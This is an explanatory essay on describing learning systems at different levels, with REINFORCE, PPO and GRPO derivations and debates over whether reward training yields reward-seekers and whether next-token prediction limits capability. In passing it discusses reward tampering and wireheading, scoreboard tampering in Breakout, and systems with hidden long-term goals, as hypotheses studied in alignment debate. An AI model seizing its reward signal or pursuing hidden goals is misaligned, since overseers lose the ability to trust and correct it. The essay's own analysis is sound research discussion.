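# Low-level and high-level descriptions of machine learning algorithms, and how each misleads about capabilities

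## Two levels at which a learning system can be described

In machine learning, a program acquires its behaviour from examples or practice rather than from rules written by a programmer. People describe such programs at two levels. A low-level description lists the operations the program performs or gives the update rule that trained it. A high-level description uses terms such as goals, plans or beliefs, or names a quantity that the program supposedly optimises. Engineers switch between the two often and mostly without problems, but mistakes arise when someone infers from one description what the system can do or what it is after.

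In the Atari game Breakout, a paddle at the bottom of the screen bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. An engineer might say that a program learning to play it adjusts its weights in proportion to the score, or that it tries to win. Either description can mislead a listener. The first does not imply that the program can't look ahead to where the ball will land, and the second does not imply that it wants points and would tamper with the scoreboard if it could.

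### The training procedure and the trained network

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple steps, mostly multiplication and addition. For Breakout, the network takes in the brightness of each pixel, passes these numbers through layers of small units, and outputs a probability for each joystick move. The weights are the adjustable numbers by which the network multiplies, and there are often millions or billions of them. They determine the network's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions and gives a probability for each action in each situation. The weights start out random, and the network plays randomly at first.

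Training changes the weights, usually by gradient descent. Separate software calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would improve or worsen a chosen number, called the training objective. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that improves the objective, and repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning, the objective is expected reward, where reward is a number that the game or a grader returns for what the program did.

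A language model is a neural network that takes in text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. It is first trained on a huge body of text to give high probability to the token that actually followed. It is often then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

Now go back to the engineer's two remarks. They are not about the same thing. What adjusts weights in proportion to the score is the training procedure. What may or may not be trying to win is the trained network, the fixed function that training leaves behind. The trained network adjusts nothing. Someone could copy its weights to another machine, delete the training software, and watch it play exactly as well as before with no reward arriving from anywhere. Even during training the reward goes to the procedure, which uses it to decide how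 far to move the weights. The network gets pixels. (The pixels may include a score display, but that is a feature of the game's screen and not of the training method.)

Most mistakes in this subject come from assuming, without an argument, that a fact about the training procedure is also true of the trained network. For example, people infer that a network must be simple because its training procedure fits in a few lines of code, or that it must be seeking reward because the procedure increases reward.

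### Marr's levels, and the one that nobody wrote

Cognitive scientists have long had a similar problem with brains, and many of them use a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. Marr's computational level describes the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to reach a solution, or get near one. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

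Marr used a cash register as one of his examples. At the computational level it does addition, and the laws of arithmetic explain why the bill doesn't depend on the order in which the goods are rung up. At the algorithmic level it might add decimal digits from right to left and carry, or it might work in binary. At the implementation level it might use cogs or a chip. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, illustrates how widely implementations can vary by noting that the same algorithm could run as Python on a MacBook, as C++ on a PC, or as a person sorting index cards by hand. A person can therefore know one level of a system thoroughly without knowing the next.

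People design all three levels of a cash register, but they supply only the top and bottom levels of a neural network. The top level is the function the network is optimised to perform. Ku and colleagues call this one of the few things about a network that we understand well, because humans define it explicitly as the training objective. For the bottom level, *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) lists what programmers typically fix before training starts: the number of layers, the units in each layer and how they connect, the objective, the learning algorithm and its settings. Anyone with the finished weights can also print them all and repeat every multiplication. Nobody writes the middle level. The network's representations and algorithms emerge in training, and researchers have to discover them afterwards, much as they would in an animal.

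At the top level, we know what the designers asked for, but we cannot infer from that objective alone what the trained network computes on inputs unlike its training data. We know the bottom level only as arithmetic, and we still have to discover, among other things, which weights do which job. Ku and colleagues grant that neural networks blur Marr's line between algorithm and implementation.

Knowing a system's training objective can still help predict its errors. Ku and colleagues report an experiment by McCoy and others on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. McCoy's group reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness shouldn't matter. They asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because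 people write "30" more often. The top-level description thus led to a correct prediction about where GPT-4's counting tends to go wrong, but it doesn't explain how GPT-4 counts.

Kästner and Crook describe a case where ignorance of what lies between the two levels had practical consequences. It involves CLIP, an image model trained to predict which text accompanied which picture on the internet. Researchers found that CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook argue that ordinary reliability testing could not have foreseen this. Showing that the label had influenced the answer did not explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers already had the training objective and the full list of weights, but they found the explanation only when they looked inside the model and discovered units that respond both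 to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

People who use Marr's scheme can still miss the middle level, because they apply the scheme to the training procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) applies it to the deep Q-network (DQN), a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. The paper describes the program's goal at the computational level as producing actions that maximise reward. The algorithmic level is Q-learning, a rule by which the program learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. The implementation level is the network's architecture and the software around it.

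Hamrick and Mohamed then take up the psychologist Gary Marcus's complaint that DQN does not really know what a paddle or a ball is in Breakout. They show that this could be two separate complaints. It could mean that the program's goal makes no mention of objects, in which case one might change the goal, or that this type of network is badly suited to representing separate objects, in which case one might change the network. The distinction is useful to a designer, but neither reading settles whether a given DQN, after training, has something inside it that tracks the ball. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, make this objection more generally, arguing that an analysis of the learning process is "orthogonal" to the question of what the network represents and which algorithms it has learned. They add that without some way of interpreting the trained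 network, one can only say that its algorithm is to run the network from input to output, which is true but tells us next to nothing.

Researchers disagree about how best to study the middle. In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that methods which match internal features to beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile to support the conclusions researchers draw from them, and that these methods need grounding in severe tests of behaviour across many contexts. Their objection concerns the reliability of the internal evidence, so it does not justify skipping the investigation and arguing directly from the update rule.

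### "Optimised for", "optimising for", "optimal for"

Three different claims about a system have almost the same wording, so it is easy to switch from describing the procedure to describing the network without noticing.

A thing is *optimised for* X if some process selected it by its score on X. If a bakery tries fifty doughs and keeps the one whose loaves sell best, those loaves are optimised for sales, even though they do nothing to pursue that goal.

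Something is *optimising for* X if it chooses its actions to get X. For example, a shopper who compares prices is optimising for a low bill.

Something is *optimal for* X if it achieves the highest X possible. A printed card with the best reply to every position in noughts and crosses is optimal for that game, even though the card has no aims.

These can all differ from one another. The shopper may never learn of the cheaper shop around the corner, and a fifty-first dough might have outsold the other fifty.

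The Breakout network is optimised for score, meaning that its training adjusted it towards higher scores. It is very unlikely to be optimal for score, since training stops when progress flattens or the money runs out. Whether it is optimising for score depends on how it chooses moves from the pixels. One network might simply keep the paddle under the ball, without representing points. Another might consider several possible moves, estimate the points each would bring, and choose the best. The two could earn the same score on the games used in training, in which case the training procedure would not favour either.

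Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, starts from this same gap in a post on its "behavioral selection model". People have predicted that powerful AI systems will pursue reward for its own sake, have a bundle of habits tied to particular contexts, or have some nearly arbitrary long-term goal. The post points out that all these predictions have the same justification, which is that a system with any of those motivations could behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. High reward in training is therefore evidence for each motivation, but cannot by itself show which one a system has.

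### Two opposite errors

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, described both of the errors that this section began with in a March 2024 comment on the forum LessWrong. He posted it under Alex Turner's essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), which criticizes a passage in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) that describes reinforcement learning as typically "creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". Turner argues that reward only controls how strongly training updates the network. Another reader had then claimed that the forum's regulars had for years missed this plain mechanical reading of reinforcement learning.

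That reading concerns policy gradient, the family of reinforcement learning methods that raise the probability of sampled actions in proportion to how well they scored. People often say that these methods "upweight" rewarded trajectories, which are complete sequences of situations and actions, such as whole games. Chan did not believe that people had missed this. He had heard it in conversation since 2016 and put it on his own slides when he taught the subject in 2022 and 2023. His evidence is one person's memory, so it does not show how common any mistake was, but it does suggest that people can know the mechanics and still make mistakes.

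Chan thought they went wrong by confusing the objective that trains a policy with the way the policy works inside, and by confusing "optimised for X" with "optimal for X". The best possible policy for getting reward might well take control of the reward signal (known as wireheading), but training won't necessarily arrive at that policy. Chan wrote that "many people were making this jump without noticing it".

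He also warned of the opposite mistake. Someone who only shallowly understands the phrase "policy gradient is just upweighting trajectories" may end up "assuming that it can never lead to intelligent, optimizer-y behavior". He saw the same mistake in the belief that next-token prediction can only produce statistical parrots, and thought people who had worked only with tiny models were especially prone to it. Philosophers call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy.

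The two arguments have the same gap. The first is that the update only makes rewarded trajectories more likely, so the policy cannot plan. The second is that the update pushes expected reward up, so the policy will find whatever yields the most reward. Both premises are true of the training procedure, but the conclusions are about the trained network, and reaching either one requires knowing something about the algorithm the network learned.

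Chan was fairly forgiving of people who assumed that training on reward produces reward maximisers. Ideal agents are easier to reason about than half-trained ones, and some researchers expected powerful AI to come close to the ideal. The most celebrated systems of the mid-2010s also supported the idea. DQN takes the action with the highest estimated future reward because its programmers wrote that step in. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searches through possible continuations before it moves. In the thread under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, one commenter similarly distinguished systems that search for high reward while they run from systems that have only absorbed habits that happened to score well, and noted that programs like AlphaGo do some of each. For such programs, "it is optimising for reward" is at least partly a description of the code. Nobody has written such a step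 into a language model trained by policy gradient, so if the model does search for reward, it must have learned to.

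## What the policy-gradient update does, and what "upweighting" leaves out

The update rule for policy-gradient training fits on one line. Ronald Williams published the simplest version, REINFORCE, in 1992, and the methods that companies use on language models are closely related to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook chapter from the RLHF Book, describes a cycle in which the policy writes answers to a set of prompts, a separate model scores them, and an optimiser takes a gradient step based on the scores. The policy then writes new answers and the cycle repeats, often for thousands or millions of batches.

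Most of what people call "upweighting" happens in that gradient step. Deriving the step shows what information the update uses, and the derivation depends little on the kind of network being trained.

### From expected reward to a weighted sum

Write θ for the network's weights, τ for a trajectory, p(τ) for the probability that the network produces that trajectory, and R(τ) for its reward. Liu, in *Fine-tuning LLMs via policy gradient algorithms*, gives a simple reward for a language model: 1 if the final answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong or badly formatted. The training objective is expected reward, which is the reward of every possible trajectory multiplied by its probability and added up:

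$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

To improve J, the software needs its gradient, meaning how much J would change if each weight went up slightly. Changing the weights changes how likely each answer is. It doesn't change the mark that a given answer would get. So the gradient acts only on the probabilities:

$$\nabla J=\sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla p_\theta(\tau)$$

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because it runs over every possible trajectory. A model that picks from 100,000 tokens at each of 1,000 positions has 10<sup>5000</sup> possible answers. If each term were multiplied by p(τ), the sum would be an average over what the network produces, and we could estimate it by sampling.

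A standard identity puts it there. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so ∇p equals p∇log p. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla J=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)$$

The software can now sample N trajectories, average their contributions, and take a step of size α (the learning rate):

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R(\tau_i)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau_i)$$

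That update is called REINFORCE. Each sampled trajectory supplies one gradient, the direction in which to move the weights to make that trajectory more probable. The update adds up these gradients, each scaled by its trajectory's reward. In its course slides, Stanford (2026) calls the result "Imitation gradient, but weighted by reward". With Liu's reward, wrong answers contribute nothing, so the update is imitation training on the model's own correct answers.

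The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before (Jang, 2026, *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*). The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the gradient for the whole answer is the sum of the gradients for its tokens. Plain REINFORCE multiplies all of them by the same reward. If the model took a wrong turn, noticed, and still reached the right answer, the update pushes up the probability of the tokens in the wrong turn along with the rest.

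In a game, the probability of a trajectory also depends on how the game responds to each move. How it responds to a given move doesn't depend on the network's weights, so those terms drop out of the gradient and the programmer doesn't need to supply a model of the game. This is why people call REINFORCE "model-free". The label describes the training procedure, but it is easily misread as a claim that the trained network contains no model of the game, which the derivation doesn't support.

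### The update on a lookup table

The simplest policy is a lookup table with one adjustable score per trajectory. Suppose there are three trajectories, A, B and C, all with a score of 0. The program turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, which gives each trajectory a probability of one third.

The program samples A and gets a reward of 1. For this kind of table, the gradient of log p(A) is 1 − ⅓ for A's score and −⅓ for each of the others. With a step size of 0.6, the update adds 0.4 to A's score and subtracts 0.2 from each of the others.

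| Trajectory | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (sampled, reward 1) | 0.33 | +0.4 | 0.48 |
| B (not sampled) | 0.33 | −0.2 | 0.26 |
| C (not sampled) | 0.33 | −0.2 | 0.26 |

"Upweighting" describes this update completely. A's probability went up because A earned a reward, and B's and C's went down because probabilities must add up to 1. If the program samples A again and gets the same reward, A's probability rises to 0.59.

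Now suppose that B would have earned nothing and C would have earned 3. The update then lowers the expected reward from 1.33 to 1.26. REINFORCE moves the policy in the right direction on average over all the samples it might have drawn, but a single sample can move it the wrong way. C's reward of 3 has no influence until the policy samples C, which the update has just made less likely. Anyone who argues that training on reward must find the highest-reward behaviour has to explain how training would come across that behaviour.

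### Baselines, PPO and GRPO

A got credit for a reward of 1 even though 1 was below average, which was part of the problem. Practitioners therefore multiply each gradient by R − *b* instead of R, where the baseline *b* is usually an estimate of the average reward. If the program in the example had used the true average of 1.33 as its baseline, A's multiplier would have been −0.33. A's probability would have fallen to 0.29, and B's and C's would each have risen to 0.35.

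Subtracting a baseline b from the reward does not change the update on average, as long as b doesn't depend on the sampled trajectory. The extra term is b times the sum of p∇log p over all trajectories. That sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. A well-chosen baseline reduces the noise from one batch to the next. The difference between the reward and the expected reward is called the advantage. With a baseline, "upweighting rewarded trajectories" is slightly inaccurate, because the update lowers the probability of a trajectory with a positive reward if the policy usually does better.

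Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes several gradient steps on the same batch and limits how far they can move the policy. It compares the current probability of each sampled action with its probability at the time of sampling. With a typical setting, an action with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 20% more likely. PPO usually gets its baseline from a second network that predicts future reward.

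Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops that second network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a multiplier of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every multiplier is zero and the prompt's rewards contribute nothing to the update. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 3* places GRPO among newer variants in a trend toward simplicity.

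These changes matter a good deal to engineers. For example, *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman) points out that adjusting the learning rate can largely make up for a change in batch size with ordinary gradient descent on small batches, but not with PPO, because of how PPO controls the size of its updates. Even so, PPO and GRPO still build their updates from gradients of the log-probabilities of sampled actions, weighted by how well those actions scored.

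### Whether the procedure climbs expected reward

The high-level description that training climbs expected reward is true on average for REINFORCE as derived above, but not quite true for many of the methods people actually run.

Discounting complicates the policy-gradient update. In long tasks, researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ, such as 0.99, for every step of delay. In the exact gradient of this discounted total, γ shrinks the later rewards that count towards an action's score, and it also shrinks the whole contribution of actions that come late in the trajectory. With γ = 0.99, that second factor is below 0.007 by step 500, so late actions would hardly affect training. Most implementations keep the discount on rewards and omit the one on late actions.

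In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2020), Chris Nota and Philip Thomas proved that the direction of the resulting update is not the gradient of any function, so there is no quantity, including discounted or undiscounted reward, for which the update is always the direction of steepest increase. They also constructed a small example in which the update converges to the worst possible policy by both the discounted and the undiscounted measure.

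A contrived example doesn't show that this happens often, and practitioners get good results with these methods. The result also doesn't apply when γ is 1, because there is then no factor to leave out. People commonly train language models this way, with a single reward at the end of the answer. GRPO doesn't climb plain expected reward either, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never gets right. The high-level description "it climbs expected reward" is a good approximation for most purposes, but someone who wants to draw strong conclusions from it would need to check which update the software computes.

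### The same update with shared weights

A neural network uses the same weights to produce its behaviour in every situation, rather than storing a separate row for each trajectory as a table would. Changing the weights for one situation therefore changes what the network does in others, even when it has only two weights.

Suppose a program playing Breakout receives two inputs, x. The first is 1 if the ball is to the right of the paddle and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the wall has a gap and 0 otherwise. The policy has two weights, w, and the program moves right with probability sigmoid(w·x). Here w·x is the sum of each weight times its input, and the sigmoid function maps that sum to a number between 0 and 1. Both weights start at 0, so the program initially moves right half the time, whatever the inputs.

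It meets the situation x = (1,0), with the ball to the right and no gap in the wall. It moves right and gets a reward of 1. The gradient of the log-probability here is (1 − 0.5) times x, or (0.5, 0). With a step size of 1, the weights become (0.5, 0), and the probability of moving right in this situation rises from 0.50 to 0.62.

The probability of moving right also rises to 0.62 at x = (1,1), where the ball is to the right and the wall has a gap. The program has never been in that situation, so no trajectory containing it has earned a reward. At x = (0,1), where the wall has a gap but the ball is not to the right, the probability stays at 0.50. The update strengthened a small piece of computation, roughly "move right when the ball is to the right", and the program will use it wherever it applies.

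Whether this is the computation the designer wanted depends on what happened to be on the screen. If the rewarded move had come at x = (1,1), both weights would have gone up to 0.5, because an update from one reward doesn't separate the feature that caused the reward from one that was merely present. The program would then be more likely to move right whenever the wall had a gap, even with the ball on the other side.

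A lookup table for the same game would have a separate entry for each of the four possible situations. With the same experience, reward and update formula, only its entry for (1,0) would change. The two programs would then behave differently at (1,1), only because they turn weights into probabilities differently. The REINFORCE formula represents that step with just the symbol p. The formula is the same for a table with three rows and a network with a trillion weights, so you can't tell from it alone what either can do.

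When trajectories share weights, an update can even make a rewarded trajectory less likely. Suppose a batch has two one-move trajectories, starting again from weights of 0. In the first, the program moves right at (1,0) for a reward of 1, and in the second, it moves left at (1,1) for a reward of 3. The average of the two weighted gradients is (−0.5, −0.75), and a step of size 1 lowers the probability of moving right at (1,0) from 0.50 to 0.38. This happens because both moves use the first weight, and the second trajectory's gradient lowers it by more than the first trajectory's gradient raises it.

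Sharing weights across choices also matters for long tasks. Suppose a puzzle takes ten correct choices in a row, and the network makes every choice with the same weights and gets each one right half the time. It solves the puzzle about once in a thousand attempts. If an update raises its success on each choice from 0.50 to 0.62, it solves the puzzle almost nine times as often, even if the batch contained no complete solution. The next batch is sampled from the changed policy, so full solutions start to appear and earn rewards of their own. People who picture training as reweighting a fixed list of trajectories will miss this, because each update changes which trajectories are likely to be sampled next.

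A network trained by policy gradient won't necessarily learn anything sophisticated. The two-weight program can't plan. A larger network might contain some computation that looks ahead, and if that computation helped produce the rewarded actions, the gradient can strengthen it just as it strengthened the weight for the ball's position. Researchers have found planning inside some networks trained with methods of this family. But the gradient can also strengthen a crude habit that happened to score well.

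Theorists can prove less about policy-gradient training when the policy is a network than when it is a lookup table. For lookup tables, they have shown that under certain conditions exact policy-gradient updates stop only at the best policy. For policies in general, they have shown only that REINFORCE converges, possibly to a worse policy.

### Reward as a learning-rate multiplier

In a footnote to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner states his point about reward and the strength of updates more exactly, saying that reward basically controls the learning rate on each pair of situation and action in the data. This follows from the batch formula, in which doubling one trajectory's reward has the same effect as doubling the step size for that trajectory alone. In another footnote, Turner concedes that the multiplier in PPO is proportional to the advantage, not the reward, a distinction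 he had left out because not all of his intended readers were technical.

The commenters argued about what else follows from Turner's remark. The commenter Chan was replying to quoted an equation from Williams's 1992 paper in which the learning rate is multiplied by the reward minus a baseline. The commenter then went well beyond the algebra, writing that "actual RL algorithms don't seem very dangerous or agenty to me".

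People often reply that future algorithms will be different. The commenter thought this a bad answer, because it could always be used to ignore present evidence, and because the core of the best reinforcement learning algorithms had changed little in over thirty years. As a recent example, the commenter cited work from the AI company Cohere in which plain REINFORCE did better than PPO at training language models on human feedback.

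The point about continuity seems right, but it doesn't support the conclusion. If researchers used much the same formula on the tiny networks of 1992 and the language models of 2024, the formula can't explain the enormous difference in what they can do. It is also a poor guide to what the next system will be able to do. The commenter may well have been right that the systems of the day were not very agentic, but the evidence for that has to come from studying those systems.

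Chan's reply that the formula had long been familiar did not persuade Turner. He thought people could explain the mathematics without thinking with it, much as an economist with a doctorate might still buy a lottery ticket every week. His example was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who could certainly explain policy gradients but, according to Turner, talks as if reinforcement learning almost certainly trains reward maximisers. Turner thought that theorists who had really absorbed the picture of reward "chiselling" circuits into a network would have been less tempted by such mistakes. Another reader asked how to tell someone who is confused about this from someone who simply disagrees with Turner. The question is fair, because a theorist could accept every line of the derivation and still expect, on other grounds, that large networks will end up pursuing reward.

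Other commenters disputed the inference itself. One noted that in many methods the multiplier is an estimate of how an action will affect all later reward, and that researchers introduced such estimates to raise total reward more consistently. The same commenter quoted a passage from *Superintelligence* to show that Bostrom had been describing algorithms that build up an evaluation function over time, rather than REINFORCE, so on that reading a fact about REINFORCE doesn't refute him.

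Another objection was that a simple outer procedure such as PPO could train a network that runs its own learning or planning algorithm. The person who raised it added that this inner algorithm might or might not optimise the reward, depending on the data, the amount of computation and other details. Another commenter, under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, dropped that qualification, arguing that if the training algorithm is trying to increase reward, and training causes agents to learn algorithms of their own, then the agents will be trying to increase reward. That conclusion needs another premise about which algorithm the agents learn. In the Breakout example, training on reward produced a policy that responded to the gap in the wall.

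Turner's essay sets aside cases where people deliberately train a system to be autonomous, so it doesn't claim that policy gradient can't produce agents. A reader asked him about one such case, in which developers spend a very long time training a powerful model to reason at length on tasks that reward outcomes. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea: "You train for agency, you might well get agency". Developers could do all of that training with the update derived above, and reward would still multiply the learning rate.

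## What next-token training implies and does not imply

A language model goes through next-token training before any policy-gradient training, and people have a dismissive summary of this stage too. "It just predicts the next token" accurately describes the training objective and the form of the trained network's output, which is a probability for every possible next token. People usually give this summary as their reason for thinking that a language model can't understand, reason or plan, but it doesn't describe how the network computes those probabilities.

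### The loss on one multiplication

The objective in next-token training is the cross-entropy loss. For each passage of text, it adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the network gave to the tokens that actually came next:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training lowers the loss. Since the probabilities of successive tokens multiply (the chain rule of probability), a low loss means that the network gives the whole passage a high probability. The gradient contains the same ∇log p term as REINFORCE, but people wrote the trajectories, and training treats each one as if it had earned a reward of 1.

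Suppose the passage is "17 × 24 = 408", and 408 is a single token. A network that assigns equal probability to each of the 900 three-digit numbers gives 408 a probability of 1/900. Its loss on that token is ln 900, or about 6.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A network that multiplies correctly and gives 408 a probability of 99% has a loss of about 0.01 nats.

A model can lower its loss by doing only part of the arithmetic. Since 7 × 4 is 28, the answer must end in 8, which leaves 90 three-digit candidates and a loss of 4.5 nats. Also estimating that the answer lies between 350 and 449 cuts the candidates to ten and the loss to 2.3 nats. Gradient descent can therefore strengthen one useful part of the calculation before the others exist.

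The loss would be the same 0.01 if the network had memorised this product, done long multiplication, or combined an estimate with a rule for the last digit. Memorising is a serious possibility. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) cites experiments in which neural networks learned random labels for millions of examples, where there was no rule to find. The methods give different results only on new problems. There are about eight billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so a network that reliably multiplies them can't have been trained on all the answers.

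The loss determines which outputs score best. If one passage in fifty mistakenly gives the product as 418 instead of 408, the best possible predictor assigns a probability of 98% to 408 and 2% to 418. Millière and Buckner write that models trained only to predict the next token have "no intrinsic preference for truthful, useful, or inoffensive language".

Producing one token at a time doesn't restrict what a system can write. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows this with the chain rule. When a mathematician writes a proof, each token has some probability of coming next given the proof so far, and a predictor with exactly those probabilities would write proofs just as the mathematician does. The same holds for any other source of text. This proves that such a predictor exists, but not that a network of a given size can implement it or that training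 would find it. The sound arguments about the limits of next-token training are about those two questions.

### Arguments from the word "just"

The best-known dismissal of language models came in 2021, before the current models, when Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots". The idea, as Grzankowski, Downes and Forber explain it in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), is that a model produces strings that people can interpret, but has no knowledge of what they mean. They point out that this is a different claim from "it only predicts the next token". A predictor could in principle use meanings to make its predictions, and a real parrot mimics sounds without predicting anything.

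People can also accept the description without drawing the pessimistic conclusion. Grzankowski and colleagues quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who calls next-token prediction an engineering fact about language models and then says it is enough for them to solve reasoning problems they haven't seen before.

The more recent *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) defends the sceptical view. It concludes that "reasoning" describes only the format of a model's output, not the logic of the system that generates it. In support, it notes that the model applies the same function for every token, and it describes the model as a Markov process, in which the next step depends only on the current state.

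Both descriptions are correct, but the current state is all the text so far, or as much of it as the model can take in. Any computer program is also a Markov process if its whole memory counts as the state. A program that checks proofs in formal logic repeats the same few processor instructions, and nobody concludes that its logic is only a matter of format. The paper also asks whether language models are logical and systematic, which is a better question because people can test it.

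Lin (2024) makes a more careful case in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, which argues against psychologists who want to replace human participants with language models. It lists six fallacies behind that idea, the first of which is equating token prediction with human intelligence. Lin grants that next-token training gives models intricate knowledge of grammar and of how words relate, and takes them well beyond memorising. But Lin holds that models have no minds, because their tokens aren't linked to things in the world and they have no bodies, experiences or intentions to supply that link.

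That argument depends very little on next-token prediction. If a lack of contact with the world rules out understanding, it does so for any system that learns only from text, whatever its training objective. Lin's objection would not apply as written to a robot trained to predict the next reading from its own cameras and motors. Lin also writes that models without lived experience cannot "truly replicate" human common sense or mathematical reasoning. The word "truly" makes this claim hard to test, because a high score on a mathematics exam could always count as imitation.

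### The redescription fallacy

The cruder arguments that next-token training limits capabilities commit what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. They conclude that a system can't have some cognitive capacity simply because its operations can be described in less abstract, more deflating terms, such as statistical calculation, linear algebra or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is a collection of neurons firing.

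They write that an argument of this kind is valid if it comes with evidence that a system of the described sort is inherently incapable of implementing the capacity. The piano example shows what such evidence would look like. Hammers striking strings can't hold a note at constant volume, because a struck string loses energy as it vibrates. This inference from the mechanics to a limit is sound because it gives a reason why the mechanism can't have that effect.

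Grzankowski and colleagues ask why the reduction should stop at token prediction. At a lower level, a language model only does arithmetic on lists of numbers, yet hardly anyone says that it is "just a number cruncher" and therefore does nothing with words. They also compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that fact can't explain why the baseball model is good on pitchers of the 1970s and poor on whisking eggs. An explanation has to describe what each network has learned.

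Their other main argument is about function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but its makers redesigned it for children, so it is now a toy. WD-40 is a good lubricant, but they think it is still just a water displacer because nobody reformulated it for lubricating. Language models resemble Play-Doh, since developers train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. This argument establishes what people optimised a model for, but shows very little about what it can do. WD-40 loosens rusty bolts whatever its function is, so a sceptic could be right that a model is "just" a next-token predictor and still be wrong about its abilities.

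Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call dismissals of this kind "Justaism". They reply that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, so by the same logic we are "just next-child producers". The comparison illustrates that a simple objective can produce a complex system.

That comparison refutes the general principle, but it isn't evidence that next-token training has produced anything like cognition. Hussain and colleagues leave that question open, and they acknowledge that the two processes differ, since our ancestors' environment may have been much richer than online text. They also note that developers now usually add reinforcement learning, so it is often false to say that a model has had only next-token training. Prediction still uses most of the data and computing power, however.

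Their criticism exempts experiments that expose particular weaknesses in language models and theoretical arguments that distinguish the form of language from its meaning. Unlike the claim "it's just a next-token predictor," those arguments identify a capacity that the models supposedly lack.

### Good output and the process behind it

The sceptics' best reply is that good output doesn't show which process produced it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that could hold any conversation because a huge team had written out a suitable reply to everything a person might say. It would behave like an intelligent adult but would only be looking up replies. Most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent.

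Lin applies a version of this objection to experiments that compare a model's answers with people's. A match between the answers is only a correlation, and very different mechanisms can produce it. Some researchers still infer from a match that the model and the people reached their answers in the same way.

Millière and Buckner accept the point, so they take "this model is a Blockhead" as their null hypothesis and look for evidence that would rule it out. They think models are more than lookup tables because models can blend patterns from their training data into new text, but they say that behaviour alone can't establish whether a model's performance reflects competence.

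Sceptics can go further and show that a model's good performance breaks down when the task changes slightly. Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025) call this the robustness strategy in *Deflating Deflationism*. It aims to undercut one justification for believing that language models have minds, which is different from showing that the belief is false. If a student's correct answers turn out to come from a leaked answer key, they are no longer evidence that the student can multiply, but the student may still be able to.

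The sceptics are right that a correct "408" doesn't show that the network multiplied, but they can't infer from the cross-entropy loss that it didn't. Researchers can find out by looking inside the trained network, and in some networks they have found planning or a model of the situation that the text describes.

### Whether errors must compound

One argument goes beyond the word "just" and gives a mechanism. Yann LeCun (2024), then chief AI scientist at Meta, put it on a slide for a talk at Harvard under the claim that autoregressive language models, the kind that generate text token by token, "are doomed". Let *e* be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

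$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 500 tokens 0.7% of the time. According to the slide, the problem can't be fixed without a major redesign. LeCun was still repeating the argument's conclusion in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but leaves open whether real systems meet its assumptions that errors are independent and that nothing can repair them. If real systems don't meet these assumptions, Miranda writes, the argument "is false as a model of the system we actually run".

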